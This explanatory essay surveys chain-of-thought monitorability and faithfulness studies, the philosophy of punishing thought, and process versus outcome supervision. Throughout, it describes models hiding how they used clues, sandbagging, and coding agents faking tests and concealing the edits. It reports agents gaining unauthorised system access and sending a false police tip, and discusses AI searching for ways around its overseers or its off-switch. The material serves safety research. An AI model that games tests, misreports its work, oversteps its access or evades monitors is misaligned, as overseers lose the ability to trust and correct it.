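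This standard is more lenient than Anthropic's, which requires the model to mention the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. It fails Anthropic's test because it lied about where the sum came from, but it passes the lenient one because it showed every step that led to the answer. The models did not reliably pass Anthropic's test, even on complex clues.

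METR also built a detector, a second model that was given the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It classified each run by whether the first model had solved the problem or used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the rest. When clues were simple enough to decode without written reasoning, it still caught about 99% on average, although many of these chains of thought were unfaithful. Skilled testers who tried to make the models hide what they were doing could make the chains of thought less faithful on easy clues but not on hard ones, and the detector still caught the use of clues.

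The detector could extract useful information from the text without assuming it was true. For example, a chain of thought that reaches a difficult result without deriving it is suspicious, whatever explanation it gives. This is why METR recommends treating the chain of thought as a tool the model uses rather than a narrative about its reasoning. An overseer can then examine the text for what it reveals as well as what it states.

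The near-perfect figures probably overstate how well this would work in practice. The researchers used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this prompt may also have encouraged the models to mention the clues. The runs with and without clues also came from different prompts and problems, which may have made them easier to tell apart. METR expects that simple behaviour, such as letting an applicant's sex affect the assessment of a CV, may be impossible to detect in the text, while complex plans will be easy to detect.

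### When the text is needed but leaves something out

A model may need long reasoning to reach a diagnosis and still depend on a detail that the reasoning never discusses. Bürger and colleagues looked for such cases by giving models patient records and asking which of ten thyroid conditions each patient had. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without one. This rules out what Emmons and colleagues call rationalisation, because the model had no answer to rationalise before it began writing.

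To measure the influence of a detail, such as the patient's sex, the researchers deleted the sentence that stated it and ran the model again many times. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and *p*₀ the share without it. The smallest proportion of correct diagnoses that must have depended on the detail is then

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the model is right 50% of the time when the record states the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, *R* is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. At least a fifth of the correct diagnoses then depended on the patient's sex, so at least a fifth of the chains of thought should treat it as relevant. Just mentioning the patient's sex doesn't count, because models often copy out the whole record before they start to reason.

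For Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, *R* averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never treated either as relevant.

The researchers also tested whether the model reasoned about everything else in the text and took the patient's sex into account only at the end, in unwritten computation. They took chains of thought from runs without the detail, inserted it at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis, and made the model answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, although the reasoning didn't mention it.

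So the text was part of the actual reasoning rather than a rationalisation, but it did not record the whole computation. A doctor could likewise do all her work on paper and still read a borderline blood test differently for a woman than for a man, without noticing it or writing it down. Her notes would be her real working but would omit something that mattered. Whether a chain of thought is the thinking or an account of it may therefore have no single answer for a whole text, so an overseer needs to ask about the particular thing she wants to detect.

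Bürger and colleagues suggest that whether something shows in the written reasoning depends on how much consecutive work it requires. A bias can slightly influence many steps without any step being devoted to it. Decoding a riddle takes a run of steps devoted to the riddle, and they expect such a run to show in the text if it is long enough. This explanation would reconcile their result with METR's, but they haven't tested it. All their models were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and none was misbehaving. Their scoring also has a loophole, because a model that called every detail in the record relevant would get a perfect score.

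### How to score monitorability

OpenAI tests monitorability by having a monitor predict a particular property of a model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why the company measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may never write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it. When a monitor fails because the text lacks the information it needs, that is a failure of faithfulness, but a monitor can also fail on a faithful chain of thought because the information is in a form it can't understand.

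OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) divides its 13 evaluations into three kinds. Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can use the model's reasoning or actions to predict something researchers can check in the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

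The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a model produces 100 programs, 20 that cheat and 80 that are honest. A monitor that flags 18 of the cheating programs has a true positive rate of 18/20, or 0.9. If it clears 64 of the honest ones, its true negative rate is 64/80, or 0.8, and it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it clears none of the honest ones. One that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags programs by coin toss scores about 0.25.

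The score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, which the blog post *CoT monitorability (2026)* describes as the score's main advantage. Many researchers instead use the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating programs and 99% of honest ones. If the model cheats 90% of the time, F1 is about 0.99. If it cheats 1% of the time, then out of 10,000 programs the monitor flags 99 of the 100 that cheat and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Half of its flags are wrong, so F1 falls to about 0.66. So F1 makes the better-behaved model appear harder to monitor, even though its reasoning is just as revealing.

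However, the product doesn't show that half the flags are wrong, which anyone acting on them needs to know. It also doesn't show how the errors divide between false alarms and missed cheating. A monitor that misses 28% of the cheating but never raises a false alarm scores 0.72, the same as the monitor in the first example, which misses 10%. Which one is better depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues observe that false alarms may be acceptable if it is easy to have the model try again.

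Intervention evaluations are harder to score, because a single answer doesn't show whether the hint caused it. Guan and colleagues compare answers with and without the hint, much as in the thyroid study, but with only 30 samples of each, random variation can look like an effect. In one evaluation, of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run, but many of the wrong answers turned out to be ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few problems showed an effect late in the run to report a score.

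### Longer reasoning and what the monitor sees

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Monitors also benefited more from extra reasoning time when they could read the chain of thought. These results agree with Baker and colleagues' work on coding agents earlier in 2025.

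Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This could be a reason to use a smaller model, which can do less reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI compared models of different sizes and found that a smaller one, given more time to reason, could often nearly match a larger one given little time, while being much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the small loss of capability and the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and at least one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

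Questioning the model afterwards, for example by asking whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. The chain of thought that the model wrote before replying gave the monitor more information than the reply did.

Results varied between tests, and monitors did very poorly on one about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. METR's expectation would explain this, since agreeing with someone takes little reasoning. The scores are also for 2025 models, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor.

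### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful chain of thought is not necessarily easy to monitor, and that successful monitoring does not show a chain of thought to be faithful. It illustrates each point with a case study.

In the first, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in its activations that was correlated with its text identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 for random patterns. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning corresponds to something that affects the answer. A jury of three other models also judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or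 incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury was right 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case the model wrote that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write beyond its allotted memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, although the functions involved all stop at the first null character.

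In the second study, the same model answered factual questions after reading that an expert favoured a wrong option. In all 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the expert's opinion had changed the model's answer. But the researchers tried seven ways to find the part of the network responsible, and none worked, so they couldn't establish whether the written reasoning reflected what had happened inside the model.

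Neither study is a strong example. The evidence for faithfulness in the first is modest, as the researchers concede, and judging whether a security analysis is correct is a different task from noticing that a model is cheating. In the second, anyone could have matched the monitor's score by checking whether the final answer was the one the expert favoured, so we can learn little about the chain of thought from the monitor's success. But the argument doesn't depend on either study. The unwritten 2 × 2 = 4 shows that a monitor can succeed with an incomplete text, and a complete text doesn't help a monitor that can't understand it.

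Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to say which links between the model's computation, its text, its answer and the monitor's verdict they have tested, and which they have only assumed. A developer who blamed the jury's failure on unfaithful reasoning might train the model to write longer and more explicit explanations, but this would not give the jury the missing knowledge of what a null character does.

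## If reasoning is action, should it answer to the same rules as outward conduct?

Some of a model's written reasoning passes the tests for action, at least if we define an intention by what it does. That doesn't mean anyone should police it. People plan, fantasise and make resolutions on purpose, and the criminal law leaves them alone until they act on these thoughts. An old legal maxim rules out punishing anyone merely for thinking.

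### Why the law leaves thoughts alone

James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge, wrote that if the law punished every improper thought, all mankind would be criminals. The legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), thinks this proves little, because life would also be intolerable if the law punished every unkind act, and we don't conclude that it should punish no acts. The law could be just as selective about thoughts. Mendlow therefore asks why it should spare a thought that is dangerous, wicked and provable, and argues that a firm intention to kill can be all three.

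The usual defence, that thoughts are harmless until somebody acts on them, may not hold for intentions. Mendlow borrows a distinction from R. A. Duff, another philosopher of criminal law. Fantasising and contemplating can be complete without any outward act, whereas a decision is left unfulfilled if nothing follows from it. Someone who merely wants her enemy dead may never do anything about it, but if she intends to kill him, she has committed herself to watching for a chance and taking it, and people are slow to reconsider decisions they have invested in. A capable person's intention to kill may therefore be at least as dangerous as reckless driving, which the law readily punishes.

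Another defence is that thoughts are hard to control. But people often form intentions after long deliberation, and these seem as voluntary as most acts. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue almost the reverse, that a person who can still drop her intention has not yet created a risk beyond her control. Mendlow answers that dropping an intention is harder than flipping a switch. We can also condemn someone who steals nuclear launch codes for creating a risk, even though she still controls it.

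American courts already establish intentions that nobody carried out, although the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought that courts could not punish intentions because only outward acts could reveal them. Under the federal carjacking law, prosecutors have to prove that the robber was willing to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary. In one case that reached the Supreme Court, the proof seems to have come entirely from an accomplice's account of the plan. Mendlow also cites Glanville Williams's example of a man who walks up to a haystack, fills his pipe and lights a match. His actions don't show whether he wants to smoke or to burn the hay, but a believable confession would.

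Mendlow accepts that bare intentions would be difficult to prove, and that trying to prove them would encourage the police to pry and to extract confessions. These are good reasons not to criminalise bare intentions, but they don't explain why punishing a thought would wrong the thinker even if the police behaved perfectly and made no mistakes. Similarly, torture produces unreliable information, but that is not the basic reason it is wrong.

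Duff argues that the law should leave a would-be criminal the chance to change her mind, because doing so respects her as someone who can respond to reasons. Mendlow objects that Duff assumes what he needs to show, namely that the intention isn't already a punishable wrong. Treating someone's firm decision as though she might not mean it also isn't obviously respectful.

Mendlow's own explanation rests on two principles. The first is that people have a right to mental integrity, which protects them from direct and forcible manipulation of their minds. The second, which he calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it may in principle use force to stop it simply because it is wrong. For example, the police may pull stolen goods out of a thief's hands. Suppose they had a device that reliably detected wicked intentions and removed them without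 doing any other damage. Using it on someone just because her intention was wicked would violate her right to mental integrity, so punishing her for the intention would violate it too.

The right has exceptions. Mendlow would let the police throw a stun grenade at a terrorist who is about to set off a bomb, even though this disrupts his intention, because their purpose is to prevent the explosion, not to condemn his thoughts. Mendlow defends both principles mainly by showing that American law relies on them, and doesn't claim to have fully justified either.

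*Think Again* (Wallace-Wolf, 2021) argues instead from the value of thinking. It holds that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, which includes believing and intending whatever seems warranted, even when it isn't. This interest protects odious intentions as well as good ones, and the argument doesn't depend on any claim about what the state may do by force.

### The same reasons applied to a model

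The argument from control is that it is unfair to punish people for what they can't help. It would have protected some models more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking almost never managed to shape its reasoning as instructed, while GPT-6 Astra usually did at similar lengths, so GPT-5.5 could rarely have followed a rule against mentioning some topic. But a developer doesn't need the model to be able to obey, because training changes the weights to make the forbidden text less likely, whether or not the model could have held it back. The argument also protects a model only if it is possible to wrong one.

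The claim that thoughts are harmless is weaker for a model than for a person. A would-be murderer usually has to prepare and wait, which gives her time to reconsider and others time to stop her. A coding agent with failing tests can go from thinking "I'll change the tests" to editing them in a moment, and many copies of it may be running at once.

A developer can measure how often a particular thought leads to misconduct by running the same model on the same task many times. Suppose that in 400 of 1,000 runs the agent mentions that it could fake the tests, and in 60 of those 400 it does. In 50 of the 400 it writes a full plan for hiding the edit, and in 45 of those it carries the plan out. Faking then follows 15% of mentions and 90% of plans. An overseer who stopped the agent at every mention would prevent all 60 dishonest runs but interrupt 340 honest ones. Waiting for a plan would reduce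 the number of honest runs interrupted to five, but would miss 15 dishonest ones.

Proof also works differently for a model. Mendlow observes that we believe people's stated intentions if we have seen them follow through before, and a developer can build a similar track record by running a model repeatedly. The chain of thought is like a diary that a suspect had to keep in order to think. But it can omit things that influenced the answer, and the track record is good evidence only while the model keeps writing its reasoning as it did when the developer compiled the record.

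Mendlow's own argument places few limits on developers, who create a model's dispositions by altering its weights directly. The Enforceability Constraint protects a model's reasoning only if the model has a right to mental integrity. Mendlow suspects that this right comes from the importance of being a person, since the contents of someone's mind make her who she is far more than her actions do. Anyone who doubts that a model is a person will therefore doubt that it has this right.

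Such a right would not protect a model from every kind of interference. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes stopping a model when its written steps express a concerning intention. This is closer to the stun grenade than to a prison sentence, because the purpose is to prevent the harm.

The argument for freedom to consider bad options carries over best from people to models, because it doesn't depend on whether a model can be wronged. A model forbidden to consider bad options may make worse choices. This is a practical reason to leave some reasoning alone, and it could stop applying if a model turned out to reason just as well under the restriction.

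### Answering for what one did not choose

Punishment is only one way of holding someone to account, and blame seems to require less. Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, starts from Jesus's saying that anyone who is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgment. Roughly, Adams counts something as directly within our voluntary control if we would do it right away when we fully tried or chose to, and not otherwise. Anger doesn't meet this condition, because we may be very angry while trying hard not to be, and may fail to get angry when we think our dignity demands it. Yet if I am furious with you for no good reason but manage not to shout at you or speak ill of you, my anger is still a fault, even though I deserve credit for my restraint.

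Adams argues that we blame people for states of mind such as anger, and not only for what those states lead them to do. In his example, two people wrong each other about equally, though one of them behaves almost perfectly. That person's offence is self-righteousness, because he does his duty with a passion for being in the right against the other person. We don't think he should have neglected his duty, so his fault can't lie in choosing to do it. He may not know about his motive, and probably couldn't get rid of it by deciding to.

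Angela Smith argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) that we are responsible for whatever reflects our judgements about what is worth doing or caring about, whether or not we chose it. Her reason is that it makes sense to ask us to justify such things, whereas it makes no sense to ask someone to justify her height. Her account covers most beliefs, desires and emotions, and even some failures to notice things. Hieronymi similarly holds people answerable for the questions they have settled, whether or not they settled them voluntarily.

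David Shoemaker objects that some attitudes belong to us even though we have no reasons for them. For example, a mother may still care about her son, a serial killer, while judging him worthless. Smith suspects the mother does have reasons, in the history she shares with her son, since a woman who gave up her baby at birth would probably not feel the same. Smith admits she sees no way to settle such cases by argument.

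If Adams and Smith are right, reasoning can be open to criticism even if it isn't an action. Smith mentions people who sincerely hold egalitarian views but still treat someone's race as a reason not to hire them, and says we can ask them to justify this too. The model in the thyroid study gave diagnoses that depended on the patient's sex, although its reasoning almost never treated sex as relevant. If it made something like a judgement about what matters, Smith's view would apply. But the influence may have been just a statistical habit, like a thermometer that reads slightly high. We would want to correct it in either case, but we could criticise the model only if it had made a judgement.

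Answerability allows us to object and to ask someone for a justification, but not necessarily to punish them. Mendlow notes that Adams thinks people are morally but not legally accountable for involuntary bad states of mind.

Adams also doubts that we should want complete control over our minds. He argues that our impulses are often better than our principles, and that we would easily become fanatics if our feelings could never resist our moral judgements. He compares a healthy mind to a government with divided powers and rejects the model of a state ruled by a philosopher-king. This is a useful warning against training a model never to have thoughts that conflict with its rules, because such a thought may be the only sign that a rule is mistaken.

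### A search that should not be running

Some writers on AI safety reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the criminal lawyers. The *Non-adversarial principle* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes designing advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. If the AI has an off-switch, its designers should work out how to build an AI that wants the switch to exist before they work out how to guard it. *Niceness is the first line of defense*, a companion entry by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in 2017, likewise treats keeping an AI off the internet only as a backstop in case it does want to harm people.

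The argument treats an AI as searching for strategies that achieve some result. If its designers rely on disconnecting its computers from the internet, their plan is to let it search for a way to get online and make sure it finds none. But its search may include strategies they never imagined. Arbital gives the example of an AI that sends mobile phone signals by timing its use of memory. Even if the search fails, the designers have wasted computing power on a program that was trying to outwit them.

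On this view, an AI's search for ways around its overseers is already a failure, even if nothing comes of it. Designers should still add safeguards, just as engineers build a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor even though they don't expect the core to melt. If the AI does try to escape, the designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

The non-adversarial principle is thus stricter than criminal law about what may go on inside a mind, but it holds the designers responsible. Arbital describes everything that happens in the computer as "in some sense, our fault and our choice", so a hostile search is a reason to redesign the system. The principle would support lowering the model's reward for writing about the search only if doing so also ended the search.

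The obvious reply is that an agent has to represent a bad option to reject it. A driver who could not imagine hitting a cyclist would be more dangerous than one who could. Arbital concedes part of this. Many of the searches we want an AI to run include searches we don't want. A sufficiently capable AI that looks for ways to fetch coffee will by default also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee if it is off. It would also be hard to build an AI that never thinks about its off-switch, because the switch exists and the best explanation of what the AI observes will include it. Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem.

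The reply and the principle are compatible if we distinguish representing an option from searching for a way to make it succeed. The driver imagines the collision in order to avoid it, and would be pleased to find it impossible. An AI looking for a way past its overseers succeeds if it finds one that works. Two pieces of reasoning can therefore mention the same loophole but differ in what would count as success. An agent that developers use to find security flaws runs a search that resembles an attack, but it succeeds when it reports the flaw to them. So a list of forbidden topics would be a poor way to apply the principle.

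### Considering, planning and deciding

An overseer has little reason to object when the coding agent writes that it could fake the result by editing the test file, because the agent is considering an option. Duff would class this with thoughts that can be complete without any action. On the non-adversarial principle, the sentence may be a by-product of searching for ways to make the tests pass, which the user asked the agent to do.

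Planning is different if the plan includes keeping the edit out of the summary. The agent can make the tests pass without hiding how it did so. Once it starts looking for a way to keep the user ignorant, it is searching for a way around an overseer, and by Arbital's standard something has already gone wrong. By Duff's standard it may not have, since a planner can still change her mind. Duff is concerned with what we owe to a person who might turn back, whereas Arbital's standard is meant to help engineers decide whether to trust what they have built. A developer can accept both by leaving the plan unpunished and investigating how it came about.

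A person's thoughts are hardest to excuse when they decide to do something, but a model's decision may never appear in its text. When it does, writing it may be part of deciding. Levy's *What Is 'Mental Action'?* describes a man called Grotto who settles on doing something only when he makes a note to do it, because a decision made only in his head isn't stable enough to guide him. Levy argues that writing the note amounts to deciding. A model that relies on its text as working memory is in much the same position when it writes "I'll change the tests".

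Grotto has done nothing to anyone by writing his decision down, and the decision is no worse than one that somebody else makes silently. The nineteenth-century lawyer Francis Wharton held that an intention loses its immunity as soon as it "makes an impress on the outside world", and on that view the note could make the decision outward conduct, and so a fair target. Mendlow objects that pointing to a physical effect doesn't explain why the effect should matter. A written decision gives an overseer better evidence and a chance to block the edit, and these are reasons to act on it without treating it as an offence in its own right.

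Developers' published rules fit this picture fairly well. OpenAI's Model Spec is mostly about outward conduct, and the company avoids grading the reasoning of its frontier models. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the reasoning before an answer can be exploratory, but it should also be continuous with the answer and reflect what really drives the model's behaviour.

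Anthropic's demand is a rule about reasoning itself, and it has no counterpart in criminal law, which doesn't require people to be honest in their diaries. The rule doesn't restrict which options the model can consider. The coding agent may write about faking the tests, but it may not reason its way to a fake and then write a misleading account of how it got there. This protects the overseer's evidence, but the rule is much harder to check than a ban on certain words, because the overseer would need some way of knowing what really drove the behaviour.

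### Reasoning as evidence of what an agent did

Even someone who thinks reasoning should answer to no rules may want to read it to judge conduct. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if people did them, and proposes designing agents to obey human law. But many laws depend on what the person had in mind. Striking a match beside a haystack may be attempted arson or just lighting a cigarette, and editing a test may be fraud or a correction. If such legal distinctions are to apply to AI agents at all, someone has to find out which kind of act an agent was performing.

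The question became pressing in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. O'Keefe and Winter contend that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise.

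The reasoning could show whether an agent sent the false tip by mistake, because it thought it was in an exercise, or to mislead the police. It also matters for judging the people involved. A developer who saw similar plans in earlier runs and ignored them is more at fault than one whose system had never produced any.

Using reasoning this way need not mean punishing thought. Mendlow faces a similar worry about ordinary crimes, since the difference between murder and an accident lies largely in the killer's mind. He suggests treating a criminal action as a single whole, so that punishing someone for it does not separately punish her for the intention, any more than for the movement of her arm. In *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, he also takes seriously the complaint that some terrorism and hate-crime laws punish people for their intentions while claiming to punish their conduct. An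 overseer could make the same mistake with the coding agent. The plan to deceive helps show that the edit was a fraud, but penalising the plan again after penalising the edit as a fraud would treat the thought as a second offence.

Running a model repeatedly can supplement the evidence from its reasoning, but is a poor substitute for it when someone has to establish what happened on one occasion. Courts manage without reading anybody's mind, which may seem to weaken the case for insisting that AI be readable, especially as investigators can test a model in ways they can't test a human defendant. They could put it in the same situation a hundred times and see whether it still edits the tests when it expects the user to check them. But the results would show what the model tends to do, not what led to this particular edit. They could also mislead if the model behaved differently because it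 recognised the investigation as a test.

### Reading a possible mind

If a model might have a mind that matters morally, reading its reasoning could itself be an intrusion. Few people would accept an employer reading all their thoughts at work. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that AI safety and AI welfare are in moderately strong tension, because safety measures such as surveillance and alteration would raise serious ethical questions if we used them on people or animals.

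Reading a model's chain of thought is more like reading an employee's working notes, which employers often do. The model writes the text during a task, the text is stored on the developer's computers, and the model's unwritten reasoning mostly remains unread. But employees can keep private thoughts out of their notes. A model that needs its text as working memory may have nowhere else to do its longer thinking, and for such a model the notes are part of its mind. Whether this matters depends on whether the model has an interest in privacy, which doesn't follow from an ability to reason or even to suffer.

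Reading a model's reasoning is also milder than altering it. Mendlow's right to mental integrity prohibits forcible manipulation, but he thinks the state can question and watch a suspected criminal without violating it. By that standard, monitoring is permissible as long as nobody uses the results to retrain the model. Observation can still have effects, and Astra wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. If a person reacted this way, we might call it a chilling effect and regret it for her sake. Overseers have a reason to regret it whether or not Astra has a mind, because they lose evidence.

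Grading the reasoning would be harder to defend if models had a right to mental integrity, but so would nearly everything else developers do to them. Mendlow suggests that compulsory schooling doesn't violate a child's rights because a liberal education engages her reason instead of bypassing it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights directly, so in this respect it seems more like a drug than a lesson. The same is true when the reward depends only on the final answer, because that training also changes how the model thinks. To be consistent, someone who objects to grading chains of thought out of respect for the model's mind would also have to object to rewarding only final answers.

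## What is the difference between supervising the process and supervising the outcome?

Developers who want more influence over how a model reaches its answers can reward the steps instead of only the final answer. Engineers first compared the two approaches to see which produced better mathematics, while safety researchers wanted to know which was less likely to teach a model to cheat.

### Two definitions and an ambiguity

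Suppose a model works through a task in *H* steps. A step may be a line of a calculation or a command to a computer, and is usually much longer than a token. Under outcome supervision, the training algorithm receives one number, *R*, for the whole attempt. Under process supervision, it receives a number *r*ₕ for each step *h*. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines *R* as the sum *r*₁ + … + *r*_H, so the two kinds of supervision differ only in how much detail the algorithm gets.

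This leaves open what makes a step good, and people use "process supervision" to mean two things. One is judging whether a person would endorse the step as a way of working on the task, before anyone knows how it turns out. The other is scoring the text of the chain of thought. A teacher who marks the lines of a pupil's working does both at once, but a supervisor can do one without the other.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. An AI could think for five hours without anyone reading its reasoning, then propose sending an email, and the overseer would judge only the proposal. This is process supervision in the first sense, although nobody grades the reasoning. A developer who rewards short chains of thought does grade the reasoning, but a short chain of thought doesn't necessarily reflect a good way of working.

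Byrnes's first reaction was that calling this "process-based" was almost a shell game, because each proposal is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody sees. Every line in a chain of thought is likewise the outcome of unwritten computation. So whether something counts as process or outcome depends partly on where the overseer divides the work into steps.

For the coding agent with three failing tests, an outcome reward depends on whether the tests pass. An endorsement reward depends on whether an experienced programmer would approve of opening the file that handles dates, or of editing the test file. A reward for the reasoning text depends on what the agent wrote before it took either action.

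### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

In the other 40% of solutions, a wrong answer would show that there was a mistake, but not where. The first mistake is in step 1 in about 12% of these solutions and in step 10 in about 8%, so no step is much more likely than the others to be where the solution first went wrong. These solutions contain 1.25 wrong steps on average, so an algorithm that makes the whole attempt less likely also discourages almost nine correct steps.

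A flawed solution can also reach the right answer. Suppose one in ten does. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 599 are sound throughout, and about 40 of the 401 flawed ones receive the same reward. About 6% of the rewarded solutions then contain a mistake, which the algorithm reinforces along with the rest of the solution.

The credit assignment problem is working out which steps led to a success or failure. If somebody marks each step, the training algorithm can reinforce the good ones. It can still learn without these marks, because bad steps appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the difference becomes visible over many attempts. But learning this way gets harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, only about 8% of 50-step solutions would be right throughout, and one more failure would provide very little information about which steps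 were bad.

### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. In one, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. In the other, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was trained to favor those with the right final answer.

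The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% for the imitating model and 23.5% for the outcome-trained model, although imitation used hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem and outcome training used at most four. But when people checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model, they found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, they fall to 4.8% and 7.9%.

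One of the problems was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are separate networks that score solutions. One learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched people's verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcomes it had learned from only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the network than working out the answer. When they used this reward model's scores for training instead of the final answers, the share of correct answers with flawed working fell from 12.4%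 to 5.5%.

Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case, since a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step may improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

Process supervision did much better the following year in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The OpenAI researchers trained a reward model on these labels. It scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying the probabilities, as in the ten-step example. Another model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored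 highest.

The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two models had learned from different data, so the researchers also compared smaller reward models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision did better at every amount of data. These results may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers, since a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels and the advantage appears only with more step labels.

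An alignment tax is the performance that a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because the method they considered safer also worked better. But they trained only the grader, kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, and left reinforcement learning for later work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* says that the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The grader could be used that way, but it wasn't in this experiment. Because the model stayed fixed, it couldn't learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as a model trained against the grader can.

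### Step rewards without step labels

Having people label reasoning steps is expensive, so researchers looked for other sources of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes two, a formal proof checker and a method called Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer.

Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time from a certain point, and 80% of the time after it takes a particular step. The step's advantage is the increase in the model's success rate, here 0.2. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages can serve as ideal process rewards, while using the success rate itself, here 0.8, can lead to a worse policy. So in principle, a developer can calculate process rewards from outcomes without asking anyone to judge the steps.

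Step rewards calculated from the probability of success inherit any flaw in how success is measured. If success means that a coding agent's tests pass, editing the test file may raise the probability of success from 60% to 100%. The edit would then have an advantage of 0.4, perhaps the highest of any available step. A programmer judging whether the edit was a good way to work would reject it. Both rewards apply to steps, but only the programmer's can correct a flaw in the outcome measure.

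Jia and colleagues also asked whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder. An algorithm can try to infer the step rewards by finding values that add up to the recorded totals. The fear was that this would require data on whole sequences of steps. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences but only 20 combinations of step and option. They prove that it is enough for the data to cover the individual steps. The error in estimating how well a new policy would do is at most proportional to

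*H*^(3/2) × √( *C* log(|ℛ|/*δ*) / *N* )

*N* is the number of recorded attempts, and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. *C* is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step more often than the policy that produced the data, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Outcome supervision therefore needs more data than process supervision by a factor that is at most polynomial in the number of steps.

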